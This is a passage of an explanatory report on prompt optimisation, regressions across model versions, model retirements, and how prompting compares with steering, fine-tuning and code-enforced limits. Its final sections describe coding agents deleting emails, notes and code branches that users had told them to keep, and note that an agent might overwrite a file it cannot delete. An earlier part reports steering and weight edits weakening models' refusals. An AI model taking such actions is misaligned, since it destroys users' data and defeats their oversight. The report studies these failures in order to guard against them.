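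These tests changed the model as well as the data. The optimisers developed the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, and the tests then ran them on four other models. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the change of model rather than the harder puzzles.

### Preparing for a different mix of cases

Another approach is to choose the prompt that does best under the least favourable conditions. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, uses distributionally robust optimisation, which replaces the average score on one set of data with

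max over prompts v of [ min over mixes Q in U of the average score of v under Q ]

where U contains every mix of cases within a chosen distance of the original one.

Suppose 80% of the shop's customers ask about deliveries and 20% about refunds. Prompt A gets 95% of delivery questions and 60% of refund questions right, and prompt B gets 86% and 80%. On the usual mix, A scores 88% and B scores 85%. If refund questions rise to half of the total after Christmas, A drops to 77.5% and B to 83%. A robust optimiser that allowed for such a rise would choose B. However, changing the weights of known cases can't prepare a prompt for a kind of request that isn't in the data, such as the first complaint about a download.

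Li tested the method on 32 small tasks, using ChatGPT to carry out the instructions. Average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and fell on six, including an 11-point drop on finding antonyms. The abstract reports a much larger gain for rewriting text in a formal style, from 61% to 85–90%, but the full list of results gives 63% and 68% for that task. The average gain is safer to rely on, though it is based on only 20 validation examples per task.

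### Why the same edit helps one task and hurts another

Knowing which edits suit which tasks might improve prompt optimisers. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in the logs of three optimisers, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. For each edit, they recorded the change in accuracy and had GPT-4o rate features of the prompt before and after. They compared edits that raised a feature's rating with edits that didn't, adjusting for measured differences such as the length and accuracy of the earlier prompt.

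The main analysis covered 2,095 edits and tested 60 combinations of feature and task type. Eleven were significant when tested individually, compared with about three expected by chance, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both involved tasks that need a sequence of steps, such as joining the last letters of several words. On these tasks, edits that added redundant information were associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2.

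Gong and Wen also report that more complex prompts tended to reduce accuracy on mathematics, but models already got 97% of those problems right, so accuracy had far more room to fall than to rise. An optimiser also often adds instructions because a prompt is performing poorly, and no adjustment can fully remove this confound. The results are reason to be suspicious of an optimiser that applies the same style of edit everywhere, but they don't yet show which edits to make.

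### Guarantees from a few hundred examples

There is a more optimistic line of research, which tries to prove that prompts generalise. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a type of theorem known as a PAC-Bayes bound. In a standard form, for a single chosen prompt p, it states that with probability 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √[ (−ln P(p) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m ]

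Here m is the number of examples, and P(p) is the probability that a language model would write this prompt before seeing those examples. A long prompt full of odd exceptions has a much lower P(p) than a short, natural one, so its guarantee is weaker. The formula penalises much the same prompts as TextReg.

Suppose a prompt has a 10% error rate on 200 of the shop's conversations, and the shop wants 90% confidence. If ln P is −20, the true error rate is at most 36%. If ln P is −80, the limit is 57%, which is nearly useless. With 2,000 conversations and ln P at −20, the limit falls to 19%.

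Madras and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify online comments as hate speech or not, with 150 to 300 examples. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", their best guarantee, from a related bound, was an error of at most 46.8%, barely better than a coin toss. The actual error on new comments was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, made fewer errors on the training comments (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on new ones (14.1% against 11.2%). The difference on new comments could be due to chance, though it is what overfitting would produce.

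The theorem assumes that the examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, so it doesn't contradict the tests by Fu and colleagues, who changed the distribution on purpose. If next month's customers resemble last month's, a few hundred conversations may well be enough for a short prompt. The bound doesn't apply once the shop starts selling downloads or switches to a different model.

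### What an average hides when the model changes

Users may switch to a newer model without changing the prompt because newer models usually score higher on average. Suppose the old model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 85.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

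Suppose a prompt produces 80 correct answers out of 100 with an old model and 85 with a new one. The new model might get ten of the earlier wrong answers right but five of the earlier correct ones wrong. Those five are 5% of all answers and 6.25% of the formerly correct ones, and studies use both measures. The loss can't be determined from the averages alone, because the same rise could involve losing anywhere from 0 to 15 correct answers.

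*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured such losses in six model families, including Gemini Flash, GPT Mini and Llama. The models rated from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query, and a rating counted as correct if it matched a human rating. The prompts stayed fixed. One asked for a rating directly, and a more elaborate one had the model grade the passage against a list of questions.

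With the simple prompt, losses ranged from 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to 28.0% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% even though it was far more accurate overall than Llama 3. The elaborate prompt led to larger losses in most version changes. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, for example, the loss was 11.5%, compared with 4.8% for the simple prompt. A procedure with more steps has more places where a small change in the model can alter the result. In 18% of Gemini Flash's losses under the elaborate prompt, the model reasoned soundly but then gave a rating that contradicted its reasoning. However, the elaborate prompt reduced the loss between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini from 28.0% to 11.5%.

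Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of formerly correct answers, but they must be shares of all answers. With the simple prompt, accuracy fell from about 58% for GPT-4o mini to 37% for GPT-5 mini. Losing 28% of the correct answers would have lowered accuracy by only 16 points, not 21. Nearly half of the formerly correct answers were lost. The lowest rate, 2.3%, may be partly noise, since repeated runs of the Gemini models showed only that the averages were stable, not that individual answers were.

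Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with this noise by asking each of 900 questions 50 times per model. They counted a change only if it was statistically significant and moved the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had higher average accuracy than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but it did reliably worse on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions. Shuffling the two models' labels produced practically no changes that met both criteria, so chance can't explain the results. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' answers varied, so the rates would probably be lower on easier questions.

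The next change, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points. Nearly all of this drop disappeared when the scoring program ignored superficial differences in format. A person reading the replies might not have noticed these differences, but they would have affected the shop's refund software, which expects a decision in a fixed format.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

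*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested several signals for predicting which answers a new model will get wrong, using open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some signals used only one model's confidence. Others compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how much more likely the new model's answer was under the new model than under the old one.

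No sign worked best on every kind of task. The new model's confidence was best for multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Confidence worked well only when the testers already knew which of the old answers were right. On one multiple-choice test, ranking answers by confidence then placed a lost answer at higher risk than a kept one 82–85% of the time. Without that knowledge, the rate was 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

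Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repairs some losses but gives up some of the new model's improvements. Of the three examples they discuss, only one had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small set of programming problems. The method also requires access to the old model, which customers often don't control.

### When the old model disappears

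Companies that sell access to models retire them on their own schedule. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and half came more than 39 days after it. Human annotators classed 40% of the late changes as repairs and most of the rest as planned updates or tidying up.

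A retirement can cause several kinds of failure, and only one of them has to do with prompts.

| Failure | What the shop would see |
|---|---|
| Dead endpoint | Every request returns an error |
| Hidden failure | The software catches the error and shows something else, such as an apology |
| Rejected setting | The new model refuses a parameter that the old one accepted |
| Changed behaviour | The new model answers, but some of the answers are different |

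About 8% of the genuine migrations were hidden failures. One application responded to the error by identifying every dog as a golden retriever. Longer notice seems to prevent many of these problems. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service. That service required customers to rewrite code, which may also have made them plan ahead.

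Kim's data can't show how often behaviour changed, because few developers seem to have checked. Only 4.5% of the messages accompanying the changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. Most developers just replaced the model's name, and only 8% of the changes altered a prompt. An application that runs again after the name is replaced may still have lost 5% of its correct answers.

### One company's migration, and what the model makers advise

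Tursio sells software that turns questions in plain English into database queries. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how it moved from GPT-4-32k to newer models. With the old prompts, the share of tests passed fell from 100% to 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. The newer models invented column names, for example, or failed to sort results when a question mentioned "the last three months". Tursio now follows five steps:

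1. Run a set of 110 questions, based on real customers' queries, on the new model.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind the failures.
3. Use the model maker's prompting guide for the rewriting.
4. Repeat until every question passes.
5. Run the older regression tests, add any failures to the set and start again.

The old prompt for extracting filters from a question was a few short instructions with examples. The new one specifies the exact output format and what to return if there are no filters, and includes an instruction to infer columns that the question only implies. With prompts like this, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months, but with this procedure a migration now takes a couple of weeks. However, repeating the loop until everything passes is prompt optimisation by hand, with the same risk of overfitting. Passing all the tests that guided the rewriting doesn't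 show how the prompt handles other questions, so Tursio would need to keep some questions out of the loop to check this.

Tursio's experience matches OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which Tripathi and colleagues quote. OpenAI warned that this model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers unstated ones less. Anthropic gave a similar warning about Claude Opus 4.7, which "takes the instructions literally", whereas earlier models interpreted some loosely or skipped them. Old prompts can therefore produce unexpected results, and Anthropic advised users to adjust them. In its guide to the earlier Claude 4 models, Anthropic advised customers to ask explicitly for any extra effort and to explain the reasons for their instructions. Anthropic adds in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* that the new model also divides text into tokens differently and thinks more in long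 sessions, which affects how many tokens it uses.

Better instruction-following can therefore break a prompt that relied on a model following instructions loosely. The shop's third rule allows a cancellation only after the customer has confirmed it. An older model may have accepted "cancel it, I'm quite sure" as confirmation, while a more literal one asks the customer to confirm again. The shop would then have to add to the prompt that a clear request counts as confirmation. If the old model always offered a return label without being told to, the shop may also need to add a line asking for one.

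The best time to find such lines is before the old model shuts down, while the shop can still run both models. It could run the same test conversations through each model several times and read the ones that went well with the old model but not with the new one. After rewriting the prompt, it should test the new version on conversations not used in the rewrite, including a few about downloads.

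## How prompting compares with training and with limits set in code

A business that has to retest its prompt on every new model might prefer to train the behaviour into the model or enforce it in software. The table compares the four main ways to make a model behave as intended.

| Method | What it can change | How fast a developer can revise it | How long it lasts | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
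| Prompting | Almost anything a person can describe | Minutes, plus testing | While the text stays in the context and the model follows it | Takes up context and can weaken other rules |
| Activation steering | Broad traits such as tone, language or brevity | Seconds for the strength, hours for a new method | While the software applies it, though it may weaken | Coherence, and sometimes refusals |
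| Fine-tuning | Habits and skills, including some that examples in a prompt can't teach | Hours to weeks | Until later training or a new model | Other abilities |
| Limits in code | Actions that pass through the software | Minutes to days | Until somebody changes the code or finds a way round it | Legitimate exceptions |

Steering requires access to the model's weights, and fine-tuning requires either that access or a provider that sells fine-tuning, so a company that rents its model may have only prompts and code to control it. Fine-tuning also has to be repeated when the company moves to a new model.

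A common view is that training is durable and prompting is brittle. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026), for example, credits preference training with "superior style fidelity and manipulation resistance" and says that system prompts struggle to keep a style consistent in long conversations. This view combines five claims: training works better to begin with, its effects last longer in a conversation, those effects survive later training, training removes sensitivity to wording, and developers want behaviour to last.

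### Whether training works better

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models the same solved examples either in the prompt or as training data. They also combined the two methods by fine-tuning models on prompts that contained examples, then including examples in the test prompts. The table shows average accuracy on 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

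| Method | 2 billion weights, 30 examples | 2 billion, about 150 | 27 billion, 30 examples | 27 billion, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 37% | 38% | 65% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | 27% | 51% | 63% | 73% |
| Both | 55% | 68% | 72% | 82% |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning with 30 examples but worse with 150, because adding more examples to the prompt helped little. Combining the two did best throughout. But the prompts contained no written instructions, so the table doesn't show how fine-tuning compares with a well-written prompt.

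The gap was largest when the model had to report the parity, even or odd, at each digit of a 20-digit string of zeros and ones. The largest Gemma model barely reached 2% with 300 examples in the prompt, but got every string right after fine-tuning on about 100. But fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting at translating rarer languages into English. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that training on so few examples damaged a skill the model already had.

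Krishna Kumar recommended fine-tuning for tasks with unusual label meanings, but a written explanation still helps after fine-tuning. When Bornschein and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in one task, both fine-tuned versions became much more accurate if the prompt said that all answers were flipped. A shop whose system uses "approved" to mean "passed to a human" should explain this in the prompt even if it trains the model on past cases.

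For style, prompting did better than training. Xu and Sheng tested eight styles, such as poetic, concise and French, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They compared a system prompt with preference training and with their own method, which builds steering into the weights. They ran 10,000 instructions with and without a prompt asking for the style, and averaged the difference in the model's internal states. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction r, which they used to change each matrix W that writes to the internal state:

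W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

The edit amplifies whatever part of each layer's output already points in the direction of the style.

| Method | Replies in the requested style | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 99% | 7.6 |
| Preference training | 82% | 7.7 |
| Weight edit | 95% | 7.1 |
| Weight edit, then preference training | 96% | 8.0 |

In Xu and Sheng's results, system prompts achieved higher style adherence than the edit, although the paper claims "substantially higher style adherence" for the edit. The edit also needed careful tuning. It worked well at the best strengths, with α usually between 1.1 and 1.4, but at 1.0 only 45% of replies had the right style.

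### Which lasts longer in a conversation

*DIAL* (2026) presents a steering method that sets how strongly a model follows an instruction. It builds on classifier-free guidance, which compares the probability of each next token without the instruction, p₀, and with it, p₁:

new probability ∝ p₀^(1−α) · p₁^α

With α at 1, this gives the same result as an ordinary prompt. In the late boots example, the 30-day rule raised the log-odds of "Unfortunately" from −1 to +2. Under the formula they are −1 + 3α, so the probability of "Unfortunately" is 62% at α = 0.5, 88% at 1 and over 99% at 2.

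Guidance requires running the model twice for each token. DIAL trains a small add-on network to imitate the effect of guidance by adjusting the model's internal state at each token. The network receives the instruction as text, so a developer can change the instruction without retraining. DIAL also gives finer control than a prompt. As α rose from 0.5 to 2, the score for expressing a requested concept rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 on a 0-to-2 scale. Stating the desired strength in the prompt didn't work reliably.

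The researchers tested how long the effect lasts by specifying a concept once and then continuing for ten turns. They compared DIAL with a prompt and with a model fine-tuned to respond to a short line naming the concept.

| Method | Concept score at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

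The score without any instruction was 0.16, so by turn 10 prompting and fine-tuning had practically no effect. Fine-tuning didn't help because the trained behaviour still depended on a line of text that appeared only once. DIAL weakened too, even though it acted on every token. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, since a model could reasonably take an instruction in the first message to apply only to that message.

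The researchers then retrained DIAL with unrelated conversation placed before half of the training requests. Its overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original version's had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. But a prompt repeated in every message scored 1.34 at turn 10 without any training, so repeating the prompt might give much the same benefit as retraining. The original DIAL combined with the repeated prompt scored 1.47.

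Xu and Sheng found a larger difference in a test with an 8,192-token context window. When the window was full, the software deleted the oldest text first, including the system prompt. The prompted model kept its style until the prompt was deleted at about turn 36, then lost it immediately. The model with edited weights stayed above 98% adherence throughout the test, which ran for up to 40 turns. Repeating the prompt in every turn also preserved the style, but it filled the window by turn 23.

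The edit is useful if software may delete the prompt. But compaction usually keeps the system prompt, and most of the recent models that Zhu and Yuan tested hardly drifted over twelve turns. Prompts are therefore more reliable in conversation than people commonly think, as long as the software keeps them in the context.

### What steering disturbs

Strong steering can make text less coherent. On Ministral-8B, steering with DIAL at its strongest setting matched a prompt at expressing seven personas, with both scoring 87 out of 100, but coherence fell from 78 to 45. Steering alone also handles precise instructions badly. Gemma-2-9B followed 89.5% of instructions about the position of a word when they were in the prompt, but only 10.5% when they were given only through DIAL. Steering works better when added to a prompt, where it raised the share of IFEval prompts that Gemma passed from 72.8%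 to 76.9%.

Steering can also weaken a model's refusals. Phi-4-14B refused to play an evil character when prompted to, scoring 0 out of 100, but scored 24 under strong steering. A filter that checks only the prompt wouldn't catch this, because the prompt doesn't contain the instruction.

The weight edit had milder side effects. Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell from 59.1% to 55.6%, and its scores on six other tests each fell by less than one point. But the method can't add knowledge or a complex character. When Xu and Sheng tried to create a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the edited model lacked the expertise that a prompt brought out. The shop could use such an edit to make its assistant friendlier, but not to teach it the returns policy.

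### Whether later training undoes a change

A developer may build a behaviour into a model and then fine-tune it for something else. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and another made them give shorter answers when asked to be brief. They then trained the models further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, and measured how much of each effect remained:

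share kept = (original value − value after training) / (original value − value after the edit)

Training on example answers left only 31% of the first edit's effect on average. The edit had cut the refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and the training raised it to 61%, although only about one in a thousand training examples contained a refusal. An average of 73% of the effect on brevity remained, but the models differed greatly. Three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen3-14B kept 29% and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. Reinforcement learning left both effects almost intact, but it used different data, so this doesn't show that it is the safer method.

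The edits hardly changed even where the old behaviour returned. Further training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, so the models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way. This means a developer can't tell from the weights whether a change has survived, and has to test the model's behaviour again after every round of training.

### Whether training removes sensitivity to wording

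Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used a single wording of the task, either a short one or one with a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' ranking scores across those wordings, where a perfect ranking scores 100.

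| Model | Before training | After training with the short wording | After training with the detailed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 billion weights | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion weights | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by 54–71% in the two smaller models. In the largest, neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two training wordings was. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but uncertain difference, and Mistral-7B showed none. Without fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model was about as stable as the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, so choosing a larger model may work as well as fine-tuning a small one.

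The result can also depend on how a tester scores the answers. On a product-search task, the largest model appeared more sensitive after training when judged by its written answers, but the increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Hua and colleagues found the same kind of scoring effect in tests of prompt formats.

When a model is trained on many wordings of a task to make it less sensitive to phrasing, the wordings can work against each other. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that for 57% of trainable weights, at least two wordings of the same task pushed the weight in opposite directions. Averaging these updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's method, which resolves such conflicts before updating the weights, nearly halved the variation in results on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models,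 with little loss of accuracy.

Methods that directly rewarded consistency across wordings were less successful. They raised accuracy, but their gains in consistency didn't carry over from the training data to the test data. A shop that trains its assistant to treat different phrasings of a refund request the same way should also test it on requests about a product that wasn't in the training data.

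### When a lasting behaviour is a problem

Durable behaviour is useful only while it is still wanted. If the shop cuts its refund limit from 30 days to 14, it can change the prompt in a minute. A model fine-tuned on a year of conversations under the old limit would need new data and another training run, or a prompt strong enough to override what it had learned. Training a model to follow rules can even make it worse at dropping them, as happened in StateWise before the final round of training.

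Training is better suited to behaviour that should stay the same when policies change. For example, OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy teaches a model to put the developer's rules above a customer's demands, whatever those rules are. The shop can then keep the refund limit itself in the prompt.

### Telling an agent not to delete, and making it unable to

Suppose a developer tells an agent not to delete files. Even if the agent obeys in 999 of 1,000 sessions, a company that runs 10,000 sessions should expect about ten with a deletion.

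If the agent runs under an account without permission to delete files, the model may write the delete command just as often, but the operating system will block it. This holds regardless of the prompt's wording, the session's length or the model's tendency to follow instructions. With read-only access to the inbox, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails could not have deleted them, even after losing her instruction.

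A limit set in code has to cover every route to the same harm. For example, an agent that can't delete a file may be able to overwrite it with an empty one. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) examined 30 incidents that users of three coding agents had reported publicly, and compared the boundary each user expected with the one the software enforced.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
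|---|---|---|
| A control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see the files before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
| The user didn't know the agent could do something | 5 | A sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes |
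| A control failed although the user understood it correctly | 3 | An agent deleted a code branch twice while 14 rules against dangerous commands appeared as active |

These counts aren't failure rates, because Yan chose well-documented incidents and classified them alone, and a limit that works seldom leads to a bug report. The largest group also includes controls that were only text for the model, such as the safety rules in the subfolder. The incidents therefore can't show how much safer a limit in code is than an instruction, but they do show that a settings page is poor evidence of protection. In the deleted-branch case, the software had loaded the rules but didn't apply them to the commands the agent ran. The developer could have discovered this by asking the agent to delete a worthless test branch.

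Software can also block too much, and in three of the incidents it stopped actions that the user had clearly authorised. One group of users had given an agent full access and turned off approval requests, but a hidden setting still blocked deletions they had asked for. With approval requests off, they couldn't approve the deletions individually.

### What code can and can't express

The shop could move much of its system prompt into code.

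| Rule | What software can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No order details before verification | Withhold the order record until the number and email address match | Explaining what the customer needs to provide |
| Refunds only within 30 days | Reject refund requests after day 30 | Not promising a refund that the system will reject |
| Changes only after confirmation | Require the customer to press a button | Describing the change correctly |
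| Replies under 120 words | Count the words and ask for a shorter reply | Choosing what to leave out |
| Case number at the end | Add it automatically | Nothing |

Setting a limit in code also makes some rules easier to revise. The refund function stores only one limit, so a new value replaces the old one. But after the limit changes from 30 days to 14, the assistant may still tell a customer that it is 30, so the shop has to update the prompt as well.

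Code can enforce a rule only if a program can check it, and no simple program can check whether a reply is kind or answers the customer's real question. The shop could have a judge model block rude or irrelevant replies, but the limit would then depend on another prompted model, which is also sensitive to wording.

Fairness is even harder to check, because each refund can be within the rules while the overall pattern is unfair. For example, the assistant might grant exceptions mainly to customers who argue. Software can count exceptions for different groups of customers, but a person has to decide which differences are justified.

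Even a rule that looks like plain arithmetic can involve judgement. A function that rejects every refund request made after day 30 also rejects one from a customer who was in hospital on the last day. If the shop allows seven extra days for illness, the code can guarantee that nobody gets a refund after day 37, but the assistant still has to judge whether a broken wrist counts as illness.
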